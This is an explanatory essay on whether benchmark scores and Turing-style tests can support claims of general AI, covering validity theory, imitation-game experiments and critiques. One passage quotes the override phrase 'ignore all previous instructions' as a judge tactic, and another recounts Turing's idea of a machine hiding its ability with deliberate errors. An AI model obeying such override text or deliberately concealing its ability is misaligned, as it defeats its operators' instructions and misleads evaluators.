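# Benchmarks for declaring general AI capability and their validity

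## From a test score to a claim of general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability, though definitions compete. Nobody can observe this ability directly, so people who claim that a machine has it usually point to a test result. The test is now usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to write short answers to word problems, and the metric is exact agreement with the answer key. The data record only the metric, so any claim about the phenomenon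 is an inference from it.

Benchmarks of this kind began as a move away from claims of general intelligence. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) recounts how early AI researchers promised to solve problems such as translation or object recognition within months or years, and how DARPA, the American defense agency that funded much of the work, struggled to tell whether they had made progress. In the late 1980s, DARPA adopted what became known as the Common Task Framework, which combined a narrow, concrete problem, public data for building a system, and a score on data that the builders had not seen. Large language models, which produce text on almost any subject, have since led people to make general claims again, now based on benchmark scores.

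### Four inferences

Suppose a company tests its model on 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, in law, medicine, physics, history and twelve other subjects. The model answers 180 correctly. The company announces a score of 90%, adds that university graduates average 70%, and declares that it has built AGI. That declaration depends on four inferences: from the answers to a score, from the score to an ability, from that ability to general ability, and from general ability to the verdict that the system has crossed a threshold. This division adapts the work of Michael Kane, a theorist of educational measurement, who treats the interpretation of a test score as a chain of inferences that each need their own evidence.

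Turning a model's answers into a score requires a correct answer key and a reliable procedure for picking the model's choice out of the text it produces. It also requires a description of the harness, the software around a model that supplies prompts, tools and memory during a test. A model that is allowed to search the web and retry each question is in effect taking a different test from one that answers once from memory. Guessing also raises scores, so a model that knew 87% of the answers and chose at random on the rest would be expected to score about 90%. Scoring rules sometimes fail outright. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an audit of benchmarks for AI agents in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks.

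The company wants to claim that the model knows law and medicine, not just that it answered these 200 questions. Part of that step is ordinary statistics. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions under which a score estimates performance on further questions of the same kind: the questions are independent of the model, they are independent draws from a single population of questions, and there are enough of them. With 200 questions, the standard error of a 90% score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 86% to 94%. Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, violates the first condition. If half the questions had circulated online before training, and the model got 98 of those right and 82 of the other hundred, then 82% would be the better estimate for new questions. Even an estimate free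 of contamination applies only to further multiple-choice questions. To call the ability "legal knowledge", the company needs evidence that success depends on knowing law rather than, say, on patterns in how examiners write wrong options.

Inferring general ability from passes in sixteen subjects is an induction, and *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains its weakness with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but those emeralds also fit the rule that emeralds are "grue", meaning green if examined before some date and blue if first examined after it. The observations cannot settle which rule to extend. Similarly, passes in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning fit the hypothesis of a general ability, but they also fit narrower hypotheses on which the model succeeds because the format is familiar, the training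 data overlap with the test, or the tasks are short and involve no tools or other people. Adding a seventeenth subject in the same format would not distinguish between these hypotheses. Varying the suspected condition would help. For example, the company could ask for a drafted contract instead of a choice among four answers, or set work that takes several days.

The verdict needs a definition of AGI, a cut-off and a reason for choosing that cut-off. The reason usually comes from a human baseline, the measured performance of specified people on the same tasks under stated conditions. One baseline is graduates who average 70% across all sixteen subjects. Another is specialists who answer only in their own field and might average 91%. The model scores far above the graduates and, given the margin of error, is indistinguishable from the specialists, so the company has to say which people its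 definition refers to. A model that averages 90% over sixteen subjects could still score 40% in physics, so the company also has to say whether strength in one subject may make up for weakness in another, a property that Reynolds calls compensability.

An argument can fail even when there is good evidence for each step. Kane says in summary that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link, and Reynolds adds that the links may not meet. One team could show that the examination score predicts scores on new examination questions, and another could show that lawyers who work with a product built on the model write sound memos. Both studies concern "legal tasks", but neither is evidence that the examination score predicts the quality of the memos. This gap has had practical consequences. Vendors of legal-research software advertised their tools as free of hallucination (invented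 or unsupported statements) because of how they had built them, but a later evaluation found hallucination on more than 17% of queries.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the same difficulty long before language models existed. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave the standard account of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure. A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety or intelligence, that investigators postulate and assume to show up in test performance. An employer can check a typing test against actual typing, but anxiety has no outside criterion that everyone accepts. The investigator therefore has to set out a set of expected relations, which Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network, and check whether the results fit it.

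"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of a questionnaire that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology examination. That result alone supports only a prediction about sweating. Other results support the claim that the questionnaire measures proneness to anxiety: it correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims, which makes it fairly safe to reject the rival idea that it measures academic ambition. The paper concludes that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences," a view that later writers on AI evaluation have adopted. The joint *Standards* of three American professional bodies in education and psychology, as quoted in *Evaluating test validity*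 (Shepard, 2016), similarly define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. A law examination may therefore be valid for choosing among human applicants without being a valid measure of anything general in a machine.

Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct can be validated publicly only if the people who use it accept substantially the same nomological network. If one person takes aggressiveness to mean assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. The condition is hard to meet for AGI because researchers have no agreed theory of what general intelligence in a machine consists of or how it should relate to narrower abilities. The philosopher Timo Freiesleben argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM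 Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) that anyone who credits language models with reasoning on the basis of benchmarks must provide such a theory. Until researchers agree on one, two careful people can read the same score without error and still disagree about whether it shows AGI.

Evidence for construct validity comes in several kinds. Content validity is how well a test's tasks cover the whole ability; a driving test with only written questions has little content validity. Predictive validity is how well scores forecast performance outside the test, as when applicants with high entrance scores go on to earn better grades. Campbell and Fiske (1959) added convergent and discriminant validity in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with those from other tests of the same ability.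 For example, a written arithmetic paper and an exercise at a shop till should rank people alike. A test has discriminant validity if its scores do not closely track those from tests of other abilities, so the arithmetic paper should not rank people just as a vocabulary quiz does.

Discriminant validity is easy to forget, but a test that looks respectable can be invalid without it. Campbell and Fiske reanalyzed a 1936 study of a social intelligence test. Three parts of the test, on memory for names and faces, sense of humor and recognition of mental states, correlated with one another at 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31. They correlated with the matching parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness at 0.31, 0.48 and 0.47. The three parts had more in common with mental alertness, which they were supposed to differ from, than with each other, so the data gave no evidence that social intelligence was a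 separate ability.

### Reliability

A reliable test gives much the same result when repeated. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity at opposite ends of a scale. They define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by very similar methods, and validity as agreement between two attempts by very different methods. In data that Kelley and Krey published in 1934, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy had a reliability of 0.82. The ratings correlated only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy but 0.74 with ratings of the same classmates' honesty, which suggests that the scores depended heavily on the rating procedure itself. The word-association test had a reliability of only 0.28, which also limited how closely it could correlate with any other measure. A test must be reliable to be valid, but it can be reliable and still almost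 completely invalid. Caban notes that when researchers test AI agents on simulated customers, a panel of graders can agree perfectly and still be grading the wrong thing if the simulation misrepresents real customers. If the invented company reran its examination ten times and got 90% each time, it would have evidence only of the examination's reliability.

### Tests as targets

Goodhart's law holds that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once the authorities relied on them for control. Let a benchmark score be *S* = *A* + *T*, where *A* is the contribution of the ability being tested and *T* is the contribution of everything else that raises the score, such as memorized answers, practice with the format, and prompts tuned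 to the test. While nobody trains for the test, *T* differs little between systems, and a higher *S* mostly reflects a higher *A*. Once money and reputation depend on *S*, developers will raise whichever part is easier to raise, and outsiders see only the sum. Cronbach and Meehl relay a useful check from the study of coaching: a test is still valid as a measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the score, but measures it poorly if only the score improves.

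Benchmarks also become less informative when they saturate, meaning that leading systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits that was used for some years to test new techniques, current methods score about 99.87%. A rising average score can conceal both saturation and contamination. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that outsiders cannot tell either of them from a real gain in ability unless developers publish results for each question.

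The best-known check of how much damage targeting does in practice came out better than one might expect. Computer-vision researchers had competed for years on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that in 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new version following the original procedure and retested well-known models on it. Performance fell by about 11% to 14%, but the models' ranking stayed the same. Newer models also lost less than older ones, whereas years of tuning to the test should have made them lose more, so Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to small differences in how they had collected the new pictures.

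That helps people who want to know which of two models is better. It helps much less with a declaration of AGI, which depends on the level of a score. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which used Kane's scheme to audit a scale of AI capability, found a similar split. It flagged six of the scale's ten anchor benchmarks because they behaved differently for models that could have seen them in training. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of 496 models (the two versions correlated at 0.998) but halved the median estimate of how price changes with capability.

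### Sufficient and necessary tests

People who propose a test of intelligence may claim that passing it is sufficient for intelligence, so that any system that passes is intelligent, or that passing it is necessary, so that any system that fails is not intelligent. A single unintelligent system that passes refutes the first claim but not the second, which only an intelligent system that fails could refute.

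An example with invented numbers shows how an examination can be a good necessary test of general ability but a poor sufficient one. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a system has general ability, that 95% of systems with general ability would pass the company's examination, and that 30% of systems without it would also pass. By Bayes' rule, a failure lowers the 10% to under 1%, but a pass raises it only to about 26%, because 30% of systems without general ability would pass too. To make a pass persuasive, the company would have to show that such systems rarely pass, which the rival explanations in terms of format, contamination and short tasks put in doubt. Adding more necessary tests does not by itself solve the problem, since a system could pass them all and still fail at something nobody thought to include.

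When a machine passes a test and critics remain unconvinced, its builders often accuse them of "moving the goalposts". Whether that is fair depends on what the critic said beforehand. The accusation is fair if the critic said that a pass would settle the matter. A critic who said only that no machine without general intelligence could be expected to pass has to withdraw that prediction, but has not changed the rules. A critic who called the test a minimum requirement has nothing to withdraw. People who set a test seldom write down which of these they mean.

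## The Turing test: procedure, results and objections

The oldest test proposed as sufficient for machine intelligence is the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test after its inventor, the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) started from the question "Can machines think?" and found it too vague to discuss. He argued that answering it from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would amount to holding an opinion poll, which he called absurd. He replaced the question with a game whose outcomes an observer could count.

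### Turing's game

In its first form, the game has three human players. An interrogator sits in one room, and a man and a woman, whom the interrogator knows only as X and Y, sit in another. They exchange typewritten messages so that their voices don't reveal who is who. The interrogator may ask anything and must then say which one is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. If asked about his hair, for example, he might say that his longest strands are about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth, but the man can also claim to be truthful.

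A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will guess wrong as often as before. If men fool interrogators in 30 games out of 100, a machine that does so in about 30 has done as well as a man. Turing leaves it unclear whether the machine should pose as a woman or as a human being of either sex, and later in the paper he gives the other part to a man. Most later experimenters have had a machine and a person both claim to be human.

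Written questions keep physical abilities out of the contest and can cover almost any subject. Turing's samples include a chess problem and a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, which the witness declines. Another asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing says a machine built for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise expose it. Success in the game has therefore always depended partly on hiding ability. The Turing Ratio, proposed in 2003, instead compares human and machine performance openly, task by task.

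Turing conceded that the game might be unfair to machines, which might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. He called this objection very strong, but said nobody need worry about it if a machine could play the game well. He was therefore offering the game as a sufficient test of intelligence, not a necessary one.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on personalized versions of the game, notes that these figures are part of a prediction, not the criterion. Contest organizers have nevertheless turned them into a pass mark of 30% deception, which a machine could reach even if interrogators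 caught it in seven games out of ten.

### Two parties or three

In a two-party test, the judge talks to one witness and says whether it is a human or a machine. The test is easy to run but awkward to score, because the result depends on how often the judge expects to meet a machine. A judge who assumes everyone is human will pass every machine. *Who are you?* describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot. Players identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when the partner was a bot.

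Experimenters also have to choose what counts as a pass in a two-party test. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes an earlier two-party experiment in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for human 54% of the time. GPT-4 would pass with a threshold of 50%, but not if it had to match real people, whom the same judges took for human 67% of the time.

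In a three-party test, the judge questions a person and a machine, knows that there is exactly one of each, and has to pick the human. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks the machine. Random guessing gives a win rate of 50%. A judge who tends to trust everyone gives the machine no advantage, since the judge must reject one of the two. By the usual rule, a machine passes if its win rate is not significantly below 50%.

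That rule is statistically weak because failing to find a difference counts as success for the machine. Suppose a machine wins 6 of 20 games. If the judges were guessing, it would win six or fewer about 6% of the time. This just misses the usual 5% significance cut-off, so the machine passes with a win rate of 30%. At the same rate over 200 games, it would fail badly. A convincing pass needs many games and evidence that the judges could detect a machine.

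### ELIZA, the Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA at MIT in 1966 and did not intend it to pass a Turing test. The program looked for keywords in what the user typed, swapped pronouns and fitted the result into a template. For example, it could answer "My mother takes care of me" with "Who else in your family takes care of you?" In its best-known script, it played a psychotherapist, a role in which turning a statement back into a question seems natural. Some users confided in it, and the tendency to see a mind behind simple text processing became known as the ELIZA effect.

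The Loebner Prize, which the American businessman Hugh Loebner sponsored from 1991, was the first regular contest modeled on Turing's game. Its organizers at first restricted each conversation to one topic and discouraged trick questions. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994), by the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, describes the first contest. The winning program, PC Therapist, offered "whimsical conversation", a topic in which irrelevant replies can pass as wit, and five of the ten judges thought it was human. Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, a woman who answered questions about Shakespeare, for a machine, and one of them thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

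Later contests dropped the topic limits. In 2008 the program Elbot deceived 3 of 12 judges in five-minute, side-by-side conversations. The contest ended after 2019 without any program winning its silver or gold medal. A test of the silver-medal type is still among the conditions of at least one forecasting question about general AI. Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, complains that fooling the judges required simulating typing errors, perhaps more than showing intelligence.

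In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test at an event at the Royal Society in London. The program posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, which gave it an excuse for gaps in knowledge and odd English. In five-minute three-party games, 10 of 30 judges (33%) chose it over a human. The organizers called this a pass because it exceeded 30%, a threshold taken from Turing's forecast. With only 30 judges, a 95% interval for the program's true rate runs from about 19% to 51%, so the result does not establish that the true rate exceeded 30%.

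The psychologist Gary Marcus said that the feat had more to do with how easily people are fooled than with intelligent machines. Nautilus, a science magazine, reported that about 50 researchers then met in Austin, Texas, where many called for a new series of tests to replace Turing's. Pantsar (2025) remarks in *Intelligence is not deception* that reports of programs passing the test have had little effect, even though almost every AI textbook discusses it.

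### Jones and Bergen's experiments

The best evidence that a machine can pass the Turing test comes from two cognitive scientists, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. They released their results as a preprint in 2025 and published them in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator had up to five minutes to question the human and the machine in two chat windows on a split screen. Jones and Bergen analyzed 1,023 games, which had a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

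The machines were three large language models, GPT-4.5, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B and the older GPT-4o, and a version of ELIZA, a program from the 1960s. ELIZA served as a check on the judges. If they could not recognize it as a machine, their failure to recognize GPT-4.5 would not be evidence of that model's ability. The researchers tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa with two different prompts. The plain prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it recent news and details of the game. The persona prompt also told it to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The researchers had picked this persona after trying five prompts on seven models.

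| Witness | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

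The percentages are win rates. With the persona prompt, judges in both groups chose GPT-4.5 over the human witness significantly more often than chance. LLaMa achieved this only among the Prolific participants, but its 45% among the undergraduates was not significantly below chance, so by the usual rule it passed with them too. The judges identified ELIZA significantly more often than chance, so they were not merely guessing.

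Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen ran another study with 15-minute games. It had 205 Prolific participants and 396 games, with nearly three times as many messages per conversation. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Judges still took GPT-5 for the human in 59% of its games, marginally above chance, and LLaMa in 56%, which was not significantly different from the human participants' rate.

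Both models did much worse with the plain prompt. Neither passed among the undergraduates, and GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Jones and Bergen deny that this undermines the pass, since every program needs instructions and a developer could train the same behavior into a model. They are right that a prompted system is still a system, but people had to choose the persona for it. Bergen suggests in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that takes.

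Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tried to keep the researchers' ingenuity from affecting the result. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the game that human participants received and asked it to write a prompt for the imitator. They then used that prompt, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. The conversations were in Finnish, which makes up little of models' training text. The researchers had registered a prediction that the model would fail, but it passed. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were undecided.

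A sample of 36 is small for a claim of indistinguishability. If the undecided verdicts are split evenly, the data fit any true accuracy from about 35% to 68%, so Finnish judges might be right two times out of three. The judges' 178 verdicts on single questions also average near chance and narrow the range somewhat. The study still weakens the idea that a model can pass only if a human designs its character, though it tested a newer model than GPT-4.5.

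### More human than human

GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% does not show that it is more intelligent than people. ELIZA, a 1960s program with a few hundred rules, won 23% of its games and GPT-4o won 21%, so ranking systems by win rate would make the two about equally intelligent. GPT-4.5's win rate rose from 36% to 73% when the researchers changed its instructions, without any further training.

Jones and Bergen explain the result by noting that judges can compare a witness only with their own ideas of how people and machines write. A system that fits their idea of a person and avoids their idea of a machine will win, even against a person. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. One of the reasons most often associated with a correct verdict was that the witness did not know something, whereas in 1991 judges had mistaken Cynthia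 Clay for a machine because she knew so much.

If judges could not tell GPT-4.5 from a person, they would pick it as the human in about half its games. They picked it in 73%, which means they noticed some difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it. A judge who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so one real person might regularly beat another. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as the model if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. Either way, the test measures how well a participant meets a stranger's expectations in a chat.

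### Objections in principle

Ned Block objected in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a machine could pass the test without any intelligence. He imagined a team writing down every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour and storing them all in a machine. After each message from the judge, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would pass any test of up to an hour, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking behind its replies.

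The usual answer is that nobody could build this lookup table. Suppose, very conservatively, that a judge chooses among 1,000 sensible messages at each turn. Four messages from the judge, about the median in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, give 1,000⁴ = 10¹² possible conversations. Eleven messages, about the median in the 15-minute games, give 10³³. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 0.8 × 10¹² bytes at two bytes each. That is less than one byte for each of the short conversations, so the model cannot be looking up its answers in such a table.

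Block's point is about the concept of intelligence, so a merely possible machine is enough to show that passing is not the same thing as being intelligent. Shieber, who in 2007 recast the Turing test as a kind of interactive proof, sensibly treated a pass as evidence that grows stronger with the length of the conversation. The calculation also depends on judges being hard to predict. If most of them ask what the witness did today and where it works, far fewer than 1,000 stock replies will cover much of the conversation.

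In John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him slips of paper with Chinese characters. He follows the rules, which mention only the shapes of the characters, and passes back other characters. The rules are so good that Chinese speakers outside think a native speaker wrote the answers. Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, because the man does everything a computer running a program does and still understands no Chinese.

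Many critics answered that the man is only a part, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorize the rulebook and work outdoors, and he would then be the whole system but still not understand Chinese. They disagree about whether understanding is anything more than the right kind of processing, and no test score bears on that question, because Searle assumes from the start that the room gets a perfect score. Someone who defines AGI by what a system can do may accept his whole argument and still call the room generally intelligent, but if the definition requires understanding, the same objection applies to every benchmark, not only Turing's.

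Turing had met an earlier form of this objection. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine would equal the brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions that it felt. Turing answered that if the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be that machine, then the only way to be sure a man thinks is to be that man, and that people avoid this problem by the polite convention that everyone thinks. He added that examiners already use follow-up questions to tell whether a pupil understands something or has only memorized it. In his example, the examiner asks a witness who has written "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" why "a winter's day" would not do as well. The witness answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day, and then has to explain why Christmas is not a counterexample.

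Turing's reply to Jefferson is a good one, but it is less convincing for language models. A pupil who has only memorized a poem cannot answer unexpected questions about it, so an examiner can use such questions to tell which pupils understand it. A language model's training data almost certainly contains a great deal of discussion of the sonnet Turing used, including his own questions. To test a model the same way, the examiner would have to find questions that nobody has written about.

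In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), Robert French proposed that the interrogator first poll people on matters they have never consciously considered, such as how good "Flugblogs" is as a name for a breakfast cereal, or how they would rate dry leaves as a hiding place. People's answers show regularities that come from a lifetime of having a human body and hearing a human language. The interrogator then puts the same questions to both witnesses and picks as the human the one whose answers are closer to the poll. French concluded that only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass, and that the test therefore detects human intelligence and not intelligence in general. He compared it to a test of flight that a helicopter would fail because the islanders who devised it had only ever seen seagulls fly.

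French's forecast has held up less well than his criticism. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues, 2022) included a word-association task in which people and programs named the first word that a cue word suggested. Human judges labeled the human associations human 58% of the time and the machine associations machine 47% of the time, for an average accuracy of 53%, against 50% for guessing. Text alone evidently provides much of what French thought a machine could get only from living a life. But across their tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that simple computer programs trained as judges told the two sources apart better than people could. French's interrogator, who compares answers with a poll, is more like those programs than like a person judging by intuition. A machine may therefore fool human judges while its answers still show the kind of statistical differences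 he predicted.

### The skill of the judge

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the fullest defense of the test in *Can Machines Think?* (1985). He argued that nothing could pass as human in open conversation without a great deal of real intelligence, provided that the judge could ask anything and knew how to probe. One of his examples is the sentence "The committee denied the group a parade permit because they advocated violence." To say who "they" are, a machine has to know something about committees, permits and politics, and a judge can make up endless similar sentences. Dennett distrusted restricted tests, such as the early Loebner contests with their set topics.

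He also explained why a short test can be good evidence in one setting and worthless in another. His example was a rule that calls a city great if, on a random day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat quenelles for lunch. The rule works well because nobody is trying to satisfy it. A small town that wanted the title could hire some musicians, a few athletes and a cook, and rent a cheap Rembrandt. The test would then have become a target, and much the same happens when a persona is chosen from five prompts to win five-minute chats.

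Jones and Bergen's judges could ask anything, as Dennett required, but they rarely probed. In 61% of games they made small talk about the witness's day or job, and they tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reasons they gave for their verdicts most often concerned writing style (27%) and the flow of the conversation (23%). The judges who did best said something strange, such as a string of nonsense, or tried a "jailbreak", a message like "ignore all previous instructions" meant to make a model drop its role. Few judges tried either, and we cannot tell from the data whether these tactics worked or whether the people who thought of them were better judges.

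Segersven and Henttonen found that half the judges in a test in Finland began by looking at language, especially colloquial spelling and slang, which they took as signs of a human. When judges relied on such cues, wrong identifications outnumbered correct ones by 35 percentage points. When they asked questions that drew on the known limits of language models, correct identifications outnumbered wrong ones by 29 points. A different mix of judges might have reversed the verdict on the same model. In an earlier test among rock climbers, a model used the slang well but could not talk convincingly about fear while climbing.

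Within a single project, Zhang and colleagues found that judges were much more accurate when they asked the questions themselves. Judges who read finished conversations about set topics were right 57% of the time on average, barely better than chance. Judges who put their own questions to both a person and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo identified the human every time. The two designs also differed in topics and models, which accounts for some of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it. Replacing human judges with AI models does not solve the problem. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test with spoken dialogue, human judges were right 73% of the time, while nine AI models averaged 45%.

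The recent passes do not refute Dennett's defense, because a model that got past lay judges in 15 minutes has not faced the test he had in mind. Jones and Bergen themselves propose trials with experts, paid incentives and sessions of several hours. Until someone runs such a trial, Dennett's claim that no unintelligent system could pass his version of the test is a conjecture. If a system did pass, the claim would also have to hold for every subject the judges had not raised.

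### Revised tests

At the start of 2026, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposed the Turing-AGI Test, which keeps the judge's freedom to choose what to test but doesn't require the machine to deceive anyone. The subject, either an AI system or a skilled professional, works at a computer with internet access, a browser and video-call software. The judge designs several days of work that the subject has not seen beforehand. For instance, the judge might train the subject as a call-center operator, then have it take calls with ongoing feedback. A machine passes if it does the work as well as the skilled human.

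This fixes two faults of the original test, since typing errors no longer help a system pass and a developer cannot tune a system to a task that the judge has not yet invented. It also fits Ng's definition of AGI, AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, much better than a chat does. The fit is incomplete because a system that answers calls well has shown only that it can learn one job, and each trial takes several days, so few jobs can be tested. Ng does not say how many judges or jobs a pass requires or how skilled the human has to be, and he reports no trials.

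Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, remove the human from the test. In their Generalized Turing Test, any agent *B* can serve as both the judge and the target. *B* talks to an unknown partner, which is equally likely to be another copy of *B* or a different agent *A* told to imitate *B*. *A* passes if the probability *p* that *B* judges correctly is at most 1/2 + ε, where ε is a small tolerance. They write this as *A* ≥ *B*. The idea is that if *A* can do everything *B* does, well enough to satisfy *B*, then *A* is in some sense at least as capable as *B*.

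Nine language models played 2,160 trials of an imitation game, and each received a score averaging its success as an imitator and as a judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 0.769, and the small Ministral 8B lowest, at 0.445. Although the game uses no fixed questions, its ranking closely matches that of a standard index built from ordinary benchmarks, with a rank correlation of about 0.97. The correlation falls to about 0.73 when only success at imitation is counted. GPT-5.4 fooled its judges 91% of the time but was right only 55% of the time when judging, barely better than chance.

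The experiment also gives Dennett some support. Claude Opus 4.6 identified a disguised Gemini 40% of the time after one exchange and 90% after three or more. Ministral, judging the same imitator, did no better in longer conversations. Extra time helps judges who know how to use it, which may be why Jones and Bergen's lay judges did no better with ten more minutes.

The game has some odd properties as a measure of capability. Mitropolsky and colleagues prove that an agent can defeat every imitator by asking for a password that only its own copies know, so an imitator's failure need not mean it is less capable. The relation is also not reliably transitive. At the strictest tolerance, *A* ≥ *C* held in just under 60% of cases where *A* ≥ *B* and *B* ≥ *C*. Of the conversations the researchers could classify, 88.5% contained questions about style, identity or a model's typical habits, while 62.6%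 contained questions of substance. When they forbade the judges to use style, identity or habits as cues, most results held but some shifted. At best, the method ranks models against each other, whereas a claim of AGI requires evidence that a model has reached a particular level of capability.

Zhang and colleagues also tested imitation of humans, but across a wider range of behavior. They used six tasks: image captioning, word association, conversation, object detection, color estimation and predicting where people look in a picture. They collected answers from 549 people and 26 AI systems, then had 1,126 human judges and 10 AI judges decide whether single answers came from a person or an AI, in 25,650 trials. Success at imitation had only a minimal correlation with standard performance scores for the same tasks. This is useful evidence of discriminant validity, but it counts against inferring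 ability from successful imitation. The result seems to conflict with the close agreement that Mitropolsky and colleagues found, but detecting imitators makes up half of their score, and their judges asked about mathematics, science and logic far more often than people do.

The most radical revision gives up imitation as a goal. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, has argued for over two decades that tests of machine intelligence should be "non-Boolean", reporting degrees instead of a pass or fail, and "non-anthropomorphic", not taking humans as the standard (Hernández-Orallo, 2020). In August 2026 he and six co-authors made a broader case in *The next Turing tests*, published in *Science*, arguing that the focus on humanlike intelligence still shapes talk of AGI and superintelligence, long after researchers stopped using the Turing test as a formal benchmark.

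According to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary by CHIA, one co-author's research center at Cambridge, the article proposes evaluating AI from three standpoints. "Diversity" concerns whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role, and does not rank systems on a single scale up to human level. "Partnership" concerns how a system affects the people who work with it, including whether they think better or lose skills. "Systemicity" concerns the longer-term effects on society as a whole. These are harder to measure than a win rate, and the last two describe the consequences of using a system more than the system itself. A developer could not announce AGI on the basis of such an evaluation, because it sets no threshold for a system to pass.

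## Single tasks once thought to require general intelligence

The argument behind the Turing test is also used in claims about chess, Go, pronoun resolution and examinations. The argument is that because people need general intelligence to do a task, a machine that does the task must have general intelligence too. But the premise is only about people, so the conclusion follows only if no narrower method can do the task. A person who could multiply two ten-digit numbers in a second would probably be good at other mathematics too, because such abilities tend to go together in people, but a pocket calculator can do it and very little else.

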